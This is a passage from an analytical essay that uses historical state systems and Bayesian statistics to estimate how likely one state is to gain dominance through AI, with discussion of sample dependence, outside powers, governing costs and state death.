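Adding up systems in one count assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the outcomes, one has no reason to treat any case differently from another. Formally, the probability of a set of outcomes depends only on how many systems ended in dominance. For example, dominance in Greece and India but not in China must be as probable beforehand as dominance in India and China but not in Greece.

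Treating the cases as exchangeable is a weaker assumption than saying that history runs at a fixed rate. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, explains that theorems about exchangeable sequences lead directly to the Bayesian calculation. Someone who regards a sequence as exchangeable, however long it becomes, has to reason as if the cases shared an unknown chance and put a prior on that chance.

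Cases can stop being exchangeable when a forecaster learns something about one of them. The course notes *Modelos Jerarquicos* illustrate this with the divorce rates of eight American states in 1981. Someone who doesn't know which states they are has to treat them alike, but after learning that one is Nevada, where divorce was known to be unusually common, would expect a higher rate there before seeing any figures. Similarly, a forecaster could treat 24 anonymous state systems as exchangeable and stop doing so on learning that one has nuclear weapons. Every system has features that no other shares, so a distinctive feature justifies this only if the forecaster has a reason to think it affects the chance of dominance.

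### The average system and the next one

If 12 of 24 systems ended in dominance, each could have had a 50% chance of it, or half could have had a 10% chance and half a 90% chance. One outcome per system cannot distinguish these possibilities, because to someone who doesn't know which systems had which chance, each system has a 50% chance of dominance either way. Repeated bids for dominance within each system could distinguish them. If every bid had a 50% chance of success, four bids would all fail or all succeed in only about 13% of systems. If the chance per bid were 10% in half the systems and 90% in the other half, that would happen in about 66%.

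The spread between systems is therefore separate from the uncertainty about their average. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials of a treatment that works better in some places than in others. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that the confidence interval for the average effect shows only how precisely the average is known, but is sometimes mistaken for a measure of variation between trials. Researchers describe what might happen in a new trial with a prediction interval, which includes that variation.

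A hierarchical model handles both uncertainties. It gives each system its own chance that a bid ends in dominance and treats those chances as draws from a common population, so evidence about one system informs the estimates for the others. The vignette *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* applies this method to a treatment tested on several subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer. Response rates may differ between subtypes, but a good result in one raises the expected rate in the others.

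Take three invented systems in which states made 21 bids for dominance and seven succeeded. Suppose that the chances in the population of systems follow Beta(2, 4), with a mean of 33%. The model then adds two imaginary successes in six imaginary bids to each system's own record:

| System | Bids | Successes | Own record only | All bids pooled | Partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 100% | 33% | 56% |
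| B | 12 | 2 | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| C | 6 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| New system | 0 | 0 | none | 33% | 33% |

This is called partial pooling. System A's estimate moves a long way towards the average because it rests on only three bids, while System B's moves less because it rests on twelve. How far they move also depends on how alike the systems are. If the population mean were the same but carried the weight of 60 imaginary bids, which would mean that systems differ little, A's estimate would be 37%. If it carried the weight of 0.6 of a bid, A's estimate would be 89%.

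Forecasters can estimate this weight instead of guessing it. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, shows how to estimate the similarity between groups from the data, together with the model's other parameters. With only three systems, though, the data would provide little information about similarity, so the answer would depend heavily on the prior for the weight.

For a single bid in the new system, the forecast is 33%, the same as with complete pooling. The spread matters only when there could be several bids. If every system had exactly a one-in-three chance per bid, at least one of three bids would succeed 70% of the time. If the chances instead follow Beta(2, 4), this falls to 64%, because in some systems dominance is so difficult that repeated bids also fail.

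### Why more ancient cases help only so far

If archaeologists and historians extended the invented list to 240 systems, and 120 ended in dominance, the interval for the average would shrink from 31–69% to 44–56%. A larger record of bids would likewise make the hierarchical model's estimate of the population distribution more precise. But even if forecasters knew that the chances followed Beta(2, 4), the interval for a new system's own chance per bid would still be about 5–72%, because the systems differ that much.

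This range applies only if the new system belongs to the same population. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* limits its predictions to new studies that are sufficiently similar to the old ones, and defines similarity in terms of exchangeability. Counting more ancient systems cannot establish that the modern world is exchangeable with them. If a forecaster gives a 60% probability that it is, and the historical average is exactly 50%, the chance of dominance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × *r*, where *r* is the chance if the modern world is different. Because *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of dominance could be anything from 30% to 70%. More ancient cases would not make *r* less uncertain.

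Someone who trusts historical frequencies could reasonably reply that the past contains large changes too, such as the spread of iron weapons, cavalry and gunpowder. If the rate of dominance stayed about the same through each of them, that is some evidence that it will stay the same through the next. But the relevant sample is then the number of changes, which is much smaller than the number of systems. If none of three past changes altered the rate, Jeffreys' prior would give a 12.5% chance that the next one does, and the uniform prior 20%. It would also be hard to tell whether the rate had held steady. If the true rate fell from 50% to 20% in some era, two or more of six systems in that era would still end in dominance about a third of the time.

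### What a small sample can refute

A small sample can still be useful. A single dominated system refutes the claim that balancing always prevents dominance, however wide the interval is.

A small sample can also count against the milder claim that dominance is very rare. If the true chance were 5%, three or more of six systems would end in dominance only 0.2% of the time. A government that would take precautions against a 5% chance could therefore act on six cases, as long as nobody picked them because they ended in dominance. The same cases would be of little use to a government whose decision depends on whether the chance is 20% or 60%. If the true chance were 20%, three or more would end in dominance about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 20% chance.

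The evidence is weaker for ruling dominance out. If none of the 24 invented systems had ended in dominance, the upper end of the Jeffreys interval would still be almost 10%.

The defence of small samples does not extend to claims about conditions that were absent from every case. Ancient examples of dominance do not contradict the claim that no state can dominate nuclear-armed rivals, since none of the defeated states had nuclear weapons. However, the argument for that claim has to rest on the effects of nuclear weapons, because the ancient examples refute any general law that rivals always stop the leader.

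## Why the cases are not independent, and how much that costs

Historical cases of dominance depend on one another in two ways. Within a single system, one decade usually resembles the last, because a state much stronger than its neighbours rarely loses its military lead in ten years. Across systems, states share ancestors, borrow weapons and institutions, and suffer the same shocks, such as invasions from the steppe. A forecaster who treats every case as independent will therefore be too confident in the base rate.

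### One decade and the next

Wilkinson's 81 codings of the ancient Near East are well suited to measuring dependence within a system because they are in chronological order and evenly spaced. Suppose we call a year "dominated" if Wilkinson coded it as unipolar or hegemonic, as he did in 24 of the 81 codings (30%). This definition is too loose for AI dominance, but counting only hegemony would leave a single episode, and we can't measure how episodes repeat from just one.

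The 24 dominated codings fall into eight unbroken runs. Of the 57 undominated codings that had a successor, 8 (14%) were followed by a dominated one. Of the 23 dominated codings that had a successor, 16 (70%) were followed by another dominated one and 7 (30%) by an undominated one. The remaining dominated coding, for 700 BC, is the last in the series.

The chance that one state dominates the system is therefore 70% if one did ten years earlier and 14% if none did. For a process with only two possible conditions, the difference between these chances is the correlation between successive observations, which here is 1 − 8/57 − 7/23, or about 0.56. It would be zero if successive decades were independent.

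The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. To calculate it, assume that the past affects the next decade only through the present one. The correlation then shrinks by the same factor at each step, from 0.56 after ten years to 0.31 after twenty and 0.17 after thirty. Adding up all these correlations multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 3.5. The effective sample size is

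81 × (1 − 0.56)/(1 + 0.56) ≈ 23.

The 95% range around the 30% estimate widens from 20–40% to 11–48%.

We can check the assumption about the past against the same list. Systems coded as dominated were also dominated twenty years later in 12 of 22 cases, compared with 12 of 57 for systems coded as undominated. The difference in proportions is 0.33, close to the predicted 0.31. After fifty years the difference has disappeared (5 of 20 against 19 of 56).

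Coding the same eight centuries more finely would add almost nothing. The table assumes that the process behind the ten-year codings also runs between them:

| Interval between codings | Codings | Correlation between successive codings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 801 | 0.94 | 24 |
| 10 years | 81 | 0.56 | 23 |
| 25 years | 33 | 0.23 | 21 |
| 50 years | 17 | 0.05 | 15 |

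Replacing the ten-year codings with 801 annual ones would take a historian years and add the equivalent of one extra observation, though it would also catch short episodes that the ten-year codings miss.

The correlation also rose over time. Wilkinson noticed that the system became more stable, with the configuration unchanged across 22 of the first 39 intervals and 31 of the last 39. The correlation for domination is 0.34 in the first 40 codings and 0.65 in the last 40, so the first 40 are worth about 20 independent observations and the last 40 only about 8.

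The same calculation is less reliable for East Asia, where hegemony and empire were common enough to count without including unipolarity. One or the other began in 11 of the 93 intervals that started without either, and ended in 11 of the 22 that started with one. The correlation between successive codings is therefore 0.38, so the 116 codings would be worth about 52 independent ones. But the calculation assumes that every spell of dominance is equally likely to end in any interval. The Zhou hegemony lasted through eight consecutive codings, while 10 of the 14 later spells ended within 25 years. This difference makes 52 too high, and it fits Wilkinson's conclusion that East Asian history divides into "stability epochs".

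### How long dominance lasts

In a Markov process, the next condition depends only on the present one. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* illustrates this with a table that gives the chance of each kind of weather tomorrow for each kind today. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances for the day after tomorrow. After enough multiplications, the forecast is the same whatever today's weather is.

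With the Near Eastern figures, a system that is undominated now has a 14% chance of being dominated in ten years, 22% in twenty and 30% in fifty. For a system that is dominated now, the chances are 70%, 53% and 35%. Both approach 32% as the period lengthens. If the rates of change stay the same, a forecast for a century ahead could therefore ignore whether the system is dominated today.

*Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations in the 'Longue Durée'* (Wilkinson and Tsirel, 2006) applied Markov analysis and several other techniques to the Indian series from 500 BC to AD 1800. According to the journal version, the series at first looks like a Poisson process, in which a configuration's age does not affect its chance of ending soon. But some configurations were more stable than others, which pointed to a Markov process. The rules of that process seem to have lasted more than 2,000 years, and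 nearly every change of configuration began in, ended in or passed through bipolarity or unipolarity. The analysis found no long-term trend towards or away from concentration.

Parts of this pattern also appear in the Near East. Of Wilkinson's 25 changes of configuration there, 20 began or ended in bipolarity or unipolarity. One of the five exceptions, Egypt's move from multipolarity to hegemony between 1390 and 1380 BC, is the change that matters most for AI dominance, although a brief unipolar stage could have fallen between the two codings. How long a state had dominated made no visible difference to whether its domination ended, either. Domination ended after 4 of the 13 codings that were first or second in a run, and after 3 of the 10 that came later in one.

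The Indian study also found regular cycles, which a simple Markov process would not produce. The long cycles lasted 300 to 1,000 years in the conference version and 300 to 400 years in the journal version. Only six or seven cycles of 300 to 400 years fit into 2,300 years, so I would not rely on them in a forecast.

The earlier estimate of a 12% chance per century that a hegemony begins in the Near East uses only decades that started without a hegemon. If the Markov description is right, it therefore needs no correction for dependence between decades. But it is based on only one case of a hegemony beginning, and with Jeffreys' prior the 95% interval runs from about 1% to about 45%.

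These calculations don't account for the same state dominating repeatedly. Assyria accounts for four of the eight runs and 16 of the 24 dominated codings. Its later kings built on the work of earlier ones. Shalmaneser III began turning tributary states into provinces, and a century later Tiglath-pileser III, who took power in 745 BC, made the practice systematic. If Assyria rose four times because it kept the same institutions, its four rises are closer to one piece of evidence about states in general than to four. The correlation between successive decades doesn't capture this, because up to 180 years separated one Assyrian run from the next.

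### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have argued about this kind of dependence since the late 1880s, when Edward Tylor compared customs of marriage and descent among some 350 peoples. He argued that certain customs occurred together because one led to the other. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases, since some peoples might have inherited or copied the same customs from a common source. This is now called Galton's problem. If fifty peoples copy two customs from one neighbour, they provide very little evidence that either custom causes the other.

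State systems can share a source in the same way. A technique of government that helps one state absorb its rivals may spread to other systems, and a dynasty may claim the territory and offices of an empire that fell centuries earlier.

The cost depends on how many systems share a source. If every pair among *n* systems has the same correlation *r*, the effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*r*:

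| Correlation between any two systems | 24 systems are worth | 240 systems are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 240 | none |
| 0.05 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Extending the record of one system keeps adding information because centuries far apart are nearly independent, but adding more systems soon stops helping if they all share a common influence.

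Anthropologists have two main remedies. One is to keep only cases that are far apart in geography and culture. George Murdock and Douglas White followed this principle in their 1969 standard sample of 186 societies. The other is to keep every case and model the connections between them, using a family tree (often of languages) to represent descent, and distance or trade to represent contact.

Suppose that 24 invented systems fall into six unrelated families of four, and that systems in the same family have a correlation of 0.5. Keeping one system per family leaves six independent cases. Keeping all 24 and modelling the correlation gives the equivalent of 24/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 9.6, independent cases. If half the systems ended in dominance, the 95% interval for the chance of dominance would be 31–69% if all 24 were independent, about 22–78% with the correlation modelled, and 17–83% with one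 system per family. Modelling uses more of the evidence, but the forecaster must know the correlation, and six families of four are hardly enough to estimate it.

### Did distant empires rise together?

The best evidence on contact between state systems comes from the sizes of empires. Chase-Dunn, Hall and Manning (1998), in *Rise and Fall*, compared the territory of the largest empire in three regions at ten-year intervals from 1500 BC to AD 1800. The regions were East Asia, India, and what they call the Central system, meaning western Asia and the Mediterranean. They then repeated the comparison in ways designed to remove misleading sources of similarity:

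| Quantity compared | Central and East Asia | Central and India | East Asia and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest empire | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| The same, without empires spanning two regions | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Change in that size from one decade to the next | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Largest empire's share of the two largest combined | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The raw correlation of 0.82 is inflated because the Mongol empire was for a time the largest empire in both regions. Leaving out such shared empires lowers it to 0.68. Empires everywhere except India also tended to grow over the centuries, which would produce a correlation even if neither region had affected the other. Comparing changes from one decade to the next removes most of that trend, and half of the original correlation remains.

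For a base rate of dominance, though, the last row matters most. It measures how much larger the largest empire was than its nearest rival, and it shows no correlation between Central and East Asia. Large empires appeared at both ends of Eurasia at similar times, but the degree of dominance within each region did not rise and fall together. The measure is crude because it ignores every state below the top two. The Indian figures are even less reliable, because Chase-Dunn and colleagues assumed the second state was very small when its size was missing. Even so, treating East Asia and the West as nearly independent looks more defensible for relative power than for empire size.

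The cases were also more independent in some periods than in others. Between 1500 and 250 BC, the sizes of the largest Central and East Asian empires had a correlation of −0.20. Earlier research summarised in *Middlemen and marcher states in Central Asia* (Chase-Dunn, Hall and colleagues, 2006) dates the start of synchrony to about 140 BC and its end to about AD 1800. Egypt and Mesopotamia also showed no synchrony before they merged, even though they traded with each other. Ancient cases may therefore be the closest to independent, although they seem the least relevant to AI.

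*World-systems in the Biogeosphere* (2002) lists climate change, epidemics, trade cycles and incursions by steppe nomads as possible causes of the synchrony. Turchin and Hall (2003), in *Spatial Synchrony Among and Within World-Systems*, look to theoretical ecology for an explanation. Ecologists know that animal populations too far apart to mix can rise and fall together when the same weather affects them all. The remedy depends on the cause. A model of trade routes would account for an epidemic carried by merchants, but not for a drought that struck two regions with no contact.

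Distance alone is a poor guide to independence. India lies between the other two regions, yet the size of its largest empire tracked theirs far less closely than theirs tracked each other. *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States* (Turchin, Adams and Hall, 2006) starts from Jared Diamond's argument that crops and domestic animals spread more easily from east to west than from north to south, because places on the same latitude tend to have similar climates and soils. If methods of war and government also spread more easily from east to west, two systems at opposite ends of the steppe could have more in common than either has with a nearer neighbour to the south. A sample chosen only for distance would then favour the two systems that are less independent of each other.

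### Fourteen systems become one

Some apparently separate cases are different periods of a single system. Wilkinson charts fourteen civilisations that began as separate systems, including the Egyptian, Mesopotamian, Aegean, Indian, Far Eastern, Mexican and Peruvian. All eventually became part of what he calls the Central system, which formed around 1500 BC when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks of war and alliance merged. Near Eastern states dominated its first phase, and Mediterranean powers dominated the next. A medieval phase of Muslim and Christian states followed, then a Western one. Western expansion after AD 1500 absorbed the remaining systems and made the Central system global.

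The number fourteen is partly a matter of judgement. An older version of the chart, in Wilkinson's *The Globalization of the World Systems with Sequences of their Power Structures* (2004), has twelve. Wilkinson also explains there that systems extended their trade and became increasingly entangled before they merged, so they began to lose their independence well before the merger date.

The dates when systems merged can change by centuries. *Waves of Conflict and Changes in the Power Configuration* (Inoue, Chase-Dunn and colleagues, 2022) dates the absorption of South Asia to 1750 and that of East Asia to 1830. Wilkinson once dated the South Asian merger to Mahmud of Ghazni's invasions in the eleventh century, but his revision added about seven centuries to India's record as an independent system.

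Grouping cases by system reduces the list based on the book by Kaufman and colleagues from eight cases to four lines of development. Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, and Rome are three cases from Wilkinson's Central system. Modern Europe also belongs to it, since according to Inoue and colleagues Europe was never a whole system separate from the Near East. Ancient China and East Asia after 1300 both belong to the Far Eastern system. India and the Americas are the other two lines, and the total rises to five if Mexico and Peru count separately.

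Egypt and Mesopotamia before 1500 BC are perhaps the two most independent systems, but they developed so differently that an average of the two would describe neither. Wilkinson judges that empire looks like the stable condition in his Egyptian series, while the Mesopotamian series comes closest to supporting the idea that multipolarity is normal.

On this account, today's world is the Central system about 3,500 years later, and the 81 Near Eastern codings are its early history. Forecasters therefore have a reason to take the codings seriously, since they describe the system being forecast. But it also means that the present is not a new draw from a population of systems. Historians can learn more about the old systems, but no new independent system can arise, because no group of states is now cut off from the rest.

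### Whether dependence makes the estimate too high or too low

Someone who trusts historical frequencies can accept that the cases are dependent and still keep the original estimate. Dependence widens the interval around the estimate but is not in itself a reason to think the true chance is higher or lower. If each decade has a 30% chance of being dominated by one state, the expected share of dominated decades is 30%, however closely the decades resemble one another.

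Critics who discount repeated codings should do so for undominated cases as well as for those that ended in dominance. The seventeen undominated codings of the Near East from 1050 to 890 BC are just as repetitive as the six successive unipolar codings under Assyria. Collapsing every run into one observation doesn't solve the problem. The Near East would then have eight dominated runs and eight undominated ones, but this base rate of 50% would result only from the two kinds of run alternating.

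Grouping related systems can also raise or lower the estimate. In the earlier count of the Kaufman book's systems and Europe, 7 of the 8 cases (88%) ended in hegemony, all except Europe. The four-way grouping puts Europe in the Central system with three of those seven, so the rate of hegemony is 75% in that group and 100% in the other three. Averaging the four rates gives 94%. Counting only the most recent case in each group gives 3 in 4, or 75%, because the Central system's most recent case is Europe.

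States learn from earlier cases, which can bias the estimate, but the direction of this bias is also uncertain. Wilkinson notes that coalitions against Assyria formed faster towards the end of his series, which might mean that states were learning to balance. If they kept learning, early cases overstate the chance of dominance today. But conquerors learn too, as Tiglath-pileser III did from Shalmaneser III. Chase-Dunn and colleagues also describe a pattern, which they credit to Wilkinson, in which one conqueror's grand attempt fails and another conqueror succeeds soon afterwards. It would be a mistake to count such a failure as independent evidence that dominance is difficult.

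However, a forecaster who starts with a definite belief should move less far from it when the evidence is dependent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of domination and gives that belief the weight of ten cases. Treating the 81 codings as independent raises the estimate to 27%, while treating them as 23 independent cases raises it to 24%. A forecaster who started at 50% with the same weight would come down to 32% with 81 independent cases and 36% with 23. The dependence leaves the two forecasters 12 percentage points apart after seeing the same record, compared with 4 if the codings had been independent.

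## What changes when there is one world system and no outside

Every past state system had land and peoples beyond its edge. China had the steppe, Rome had the Germanic tribes, and early modern Europe had Russia and the Americas. Once Western expansion merged the separate systems into one, no outside remained. A base rate from the older systems applies today only if this change and the others that came with it left the chance of dominance roughly the same.

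### Help from the edges

Ludwig Dehio, a German archivist and historian, argued after the Second World War that Europe had escaped hegemony because powers on its western and eastern edges helped to prevent it. *Ludwig Dehio* (1988), an essay in the journal *The Federalist*, quotes him at length. Whenever Spain, France or Germany threatened to master the continent, the other states formed a coalition, and for four centuries the coalition always won. Dehio thought the edge powers restored the balance each time by adding "new weights" to the coalition. The maritime powers in the west brought the resources of overseas territories, and Russia brought those of the Eurasian interior. But these powers were also expanding outside Europe, and by 1945 they had outgrown the states whose independence they had preserved.

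A global system has no outside powers, so if one state came close to subduing the rest through AI, no newcomer could join the losing side. On Dehio's account, this makes dominance more likely today than it was in Europe.

Dehio's argument also affects how much we can learn from Europe's record. By the conventional list, five bids for dominance failed there, which gives an estimated 8% chance of success per bid under Jeffreys' prior. If outside help decided all five, they are no evidence about a system without an outside, and the estimate returns to the prior's 50%. A forecaster who is unsure whether Dehio is right and gives each bid half its usual weight gets 14%.

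Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, tested several of Dehio's generalisations for 1494 to 1945. He found that peaks in the concentration of power within Europe alternated with peaks in the concentration of power worldwide. He concluded that the rise of a challenger on the continent helped cause global power to concentrate again. This fits Dehio's account of the western wing, but it cannot show that the coalitions would have lost without outside help.

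The missing reserve may matter less than it first seems, for two reasons. First, Dehio treated Russia as part of Europe's political system, though he thought it alien to the West. If Britain and Russia were already inside the system, then strong members that were hard to reach saved the others, and the global system still has such members. Second, new counterweights can come from growth within a system. China was poor in 1950 and now has the world's second-largest economy. But that growth took decades, and a lead in AI might become decisive much sooner.

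Outsiders sometimes conquered a system instead of restoring its balance. In Wilkinson's East Asian series, hegemony or empire began 11 times, at least four of them under dynasties from the northern frontier (one Mongol and three Manchu). Without those four, the rate of 40% per century would fall to about 27%. Having no outside therefore removes some potential dominators as well as some potential rescuers.

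Having no outside also removes a threat to a state that is already dominant. *War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) describes a premodern pattern in which peoples outside an empire gradually learned its methods of war and then overthrew it. A global empire would have no such neighbours, so it might last longer. The Near East supports this idea less, because its leading states lost their positions through domestic troubles, which a global leader could still face.

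Dehio's work also includes an early warning against assuming that a pattern from one system will hold in another. Before and during the First World War, German historians such as Otto Hintze reasoned that the world would balance against Britain's navy as Europe had balanced against its strongest land power. They expected Germany to lead the resistance and other peoples to join. Instead, a coalition formed against Germany. According to Thompson, Dehio thought the historians had made this mistake because they believed world politics worked the same way as politics on the continent. Dehio also warned against using the results of past struggles between hegemony and balance to infer the result of a future one. He thought the globe was tending towards unity but left open how that might happen.

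### Distance

The present system is much larger than its predecessors, which ought to make it harder to dominate. Gilpin uses the economist Kenneth Boulding's term "loss-of-strength gradient" for the rate at which a state's military and political power declines with distance from its home base. Better transport makes the gradient less steep. Gilpin's examples include the thoroughbred horse, the sailing ship, the railway and the internal-combustion engine. He associates the rise of great empires with large reductions in the cost of transport.

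Suppose a leading state has a strength of 100 at home and a rival has 40. If the leader loses 2 units of strength for every 100 km from home, it is stronger than the rival on the rival's own territory only if that territory is within 3,000 km. Halving the loss doubles this distance to 6,000 km. But no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so once the loss falls below 0.3 units per 100 km, the leader is stronger than the rival wherever the rival is.

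The whole planet already takes less time to cross than most ancient systems did. A courier covering 80 km a day needed 25 days to travel 2,000 km, while an aircraft flying at 900 km/h could cover 20,000 km in about 22 hours. Distance weakens cyberattacks almost not at all, but it still weakens armies, which have to move soldiers and supplies. Gilpin gives the American failure in the jungles of Southeast Asia as a modern example of a natural barrier.

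Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The Aegean helped keep Persia out of Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a line of communication. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, yet the Medes united mountainous Iran. Geography matters less than what states can do with the transport they have, so the size of the present system is a weak reason to lower the estimate.

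### The cost of governing what one has taken

A state that can defeat its rivals must still control them. Kaufman and colleagues proposed several explanations of why some systems stayed balanced and others did not, and two bear directly on the present. One is the expansion of the system. As an empire annexes the states on its border, it puts pressure on tribes previously outside the system, which then form states of their own to resist. The other is administrative capacity, meaning how well a state can govern its conquests and use them to gain more power.

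These were hypotheses for the case studies to examine. In their joint article, the contributors concluded that recent versions of balance-of-power theory leave out the factors that best explain why some systems stayed balanced and others came under hegemony. System expansion and administrative capacity are two such factors, because neither depends on threatened states deciding to balance. System expansion can no longer prevent hegemony, since no unclaimed borderlands remain in which new states could form. Whether limited administrative capacity still can may depend on AI.

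Gilpin expects a state to expand until the cost of the next step exceeds its benefit. He cites the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that an empire's costs tend to grow geometrically with its size while its resources grow only arithmetically. For example, suppose each province yields 10 units of revenue, and the total cost of governing is 2 units for one province and doubles with each one added. The fourth province adds 8 units of cost, which is less than its revenue, but the fifth would add 16, so the state stops at four.

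If AI cut all these costs by 90%, the empire would still stop at only seven provinces instead of four, because costs would keep doubling with each province. But if AI made every province cost the same 1 unit to govern, cost would no longer limit the empire's size. AI dominance therefore depends much more on whether AI could prevent the coordination and loyalty problems that make large empires disproportionately expensive than on whether it makes clerks and police cheaper.

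*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could remove this need by replacing those people. The paper is about seizing power within a country, but a foreign ruler also depends on officials and soldiers, who may refuse orders or try to rule independently. Provincial governors repeatedly broke away from old empires, and a government that could trust its AI systems would need fewer governors.

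Military history gives a reason for doubt. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but much less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to mechanisation, because armies that moved in vehicles had less contact with local people and so found it harder to learn who was an insurgent.

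AI could worsen this problem by taking even more soldiers off the streets, or solve it through surveillance that needs no local informants. It could also help the insurgents. Greater firepower has not guaranteed control in the past, but we cannot tell from the historical evidence which of these effects would be largest.

### Nationalism and the profits of conquest

Premodern rulers could often take over a province by replacing its ruling class, because most of the population had little stake in who collected the taxes. Gilpin argues that empires were large but commanded the loyalty of only a small share of their inhabitants, while city-states had devoted citizens but could not easily absorb new ones. The nation-state combined large size with intense loyalty, and he gives this as one reason for its success.

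Nationalism strengthens a leading state, but also every state it might want to control. Kaufman and colleagues expect people with strong local identities to rebel more often, which would make empires less stable. They cite the political scientist Robert Jackson, who thought nationalism and the international acceptance of self-determination were critical in breaking up the European colonial empires.

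Nationalism lowers the chance of a universal empire more than it lowers the chance of AI dominance, because dominance does not require direct rule. The Soviet Union controlled the foreign policy of several eastern European states for four decades, although their governments kept their own flags, ministries and borders. Its troops suppressed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and ended a programme of reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Nationalism made this control harder to maintain but did not prevent it.

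The motive for conquest has changed as well. Gilpin explains that when farming methods improved slowly, a state could become much richer mainly by acquiring land and people to work it. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, a gain that once required conquering a state of equal size. World markets also let a strong state profit from foreign resources without governing the places they come from.

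Scholars disagree about whether conquering an industrial economy still pays. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) says that it can, if the conqueror is ruthless enough. Modern societies produce a large surplus for an occupier to take, and their centralised communications and transport make them easier to police. His cases include Nazi-occupied western Europe, from which Germany extracted a great deal despite resistance. Stephen Brooks replied in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that companies in advanced economies now spread production across many countries, so a conqueror might capture one stage of it and lose access to the rest.

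Advanced computer chips illustrate Brooks's point. A state that seized Taiwan's chip factories intact would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan, whose governments could refuse to supply them. The argument is weaker for a state that could coerce all the suppliers at once. AI might also raise the profits of conquest if it let an occupier run captured factories without the local workforce. Profits in Liberman's cases depended on making the occupied population work, and Brooks doubted that anyone could compel highly skilled workers to innovate.

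Fear may also be a more relevant motive than profit. A government that thought a rival's AI might soon threaten its survival could try to disable the rival even at an economic loss. Lower returns to conquest weaken one reason for seeking dominance, but they do little to reduce the fear between rivals that many forecasts of an AI race are based on.

### How often states die

Violent state death has become much rarer since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defined state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. She counted 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Fifty were violent, nearly all before 1945. The usual later examples are South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and lost the next year.

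A rough calculation shows the size of the decline. Suppose that these were the only two violent deaths after 1945, and that there were on average 50 states before that year and 140 after it. The table gives the resulting rates:

| Period | Violent deaths | State-years | Deaths per state per year | Chance of violent death in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | 48 | 6,450 | 0.74% | 53% |
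| 1945–2000 | 2 | 7,700 | 0.026% | 2.6% |

The annual rate of state deaths falls by a factor of nearly 30 from the earlier period to the later one. Because the later period has only two deaths, the 95% range for its rate is wide, from about 0.003% to 0.09%, but even the top of this range is about an eighth of the earlier rate. Different assumptions about the number of states would change these figures, but the rate would still fall.

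Dividing a historical estimate of dominance by 30 would still be a mistake. Fazal's definition requires a *formal* loss of control, so it excludes the Soviet satellites. She also found that after 1945, states that might once have annexed a country tended to replace its government instead. The decline therefore applies much more to empire than to hegemony or AI dominance.

How far the decline in conquest would continue under a dominant state depends on what caused the decline. Fazal attributes much of it to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Trade and nuclear deterrence may also have contributed. A norm can restrain a state that fears punishment or shares the belief behind it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait, a coalition led by the world's strongest state drove it out. If the strongest state were the conqueror and its rivals could not resist, only its own beliefs and domestic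 politics would restrain it. The rarity of conquest over more than half a century is therefore weaker evidence about how the strongest state would behave than about how other states would.

Babones argues in *Sovereignty in the Millennial World-System* that state sovereignty has already broken down. He says that since 1945, major powers have accepted one another's right to settle the internal affairs of their client states, and that since 1991 the United States has exercised this authority almost worldwide. But the United States has not controlled the foreign policy of Russia or China, so the period after 1991 still counts as unipolarity, not hegemony. If it counted as hegemony, the global system would be one success in one case, and the estimate with Jeffreys' prior would rise from 25% to 75%. Babones's argument does show that states can keep their borders while losing much of their independence.

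Over the past 12,000 years, many small polities merged into far fewer large ones, as Chase-Dunn and colleagues describe in *Cycles of Rise and Fall*. Decolonisation reversed the trend, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

We can infer little about the chance of dominance from the number of states unless we know how many of them could hold out alone. If a leading state had a 99% chance of imposing its will on each of 192 others, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 15% chance of succeeding with all of them. But the outcomes would not be independent, because a state able to overcome the strongest few could probably coerce the rest. More states also means more governments that might leave resistance to others.

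### Which way the differences point

The table collects the differences and the direction in which each one moves the estimate of AI dominance:

| Difference from past systems | Mechanism | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No outside powers to join a coalition | Rivals cannot draw on new resources from beyond the system | Raises it |
| No outside conquerors | Fewer states can make a bid, but a dominant state faces fewer threats | Lowers the chance that dominance begins, raises the chance that it lasts |
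| Faster transport and communication | The leader loses less strength with distance | Raises it |
| AI might do the work of governing | Control needs fewer officials and soldiers | Raises it if costs stop growing faster than size |
| Nationalism | Populations resist foreign control | Lowers it, though less than for empire |
| Wealth depends less on land | Conquest offers smaller gains | Probably lowers it, but the evidence is disputed |
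| Norm against conquest | Other states punish annexation | Lowers it slightly, since AI dominance does not require annexation |
| More states | The leader has more states to subdue, but they find it harder to act together | Unclear |

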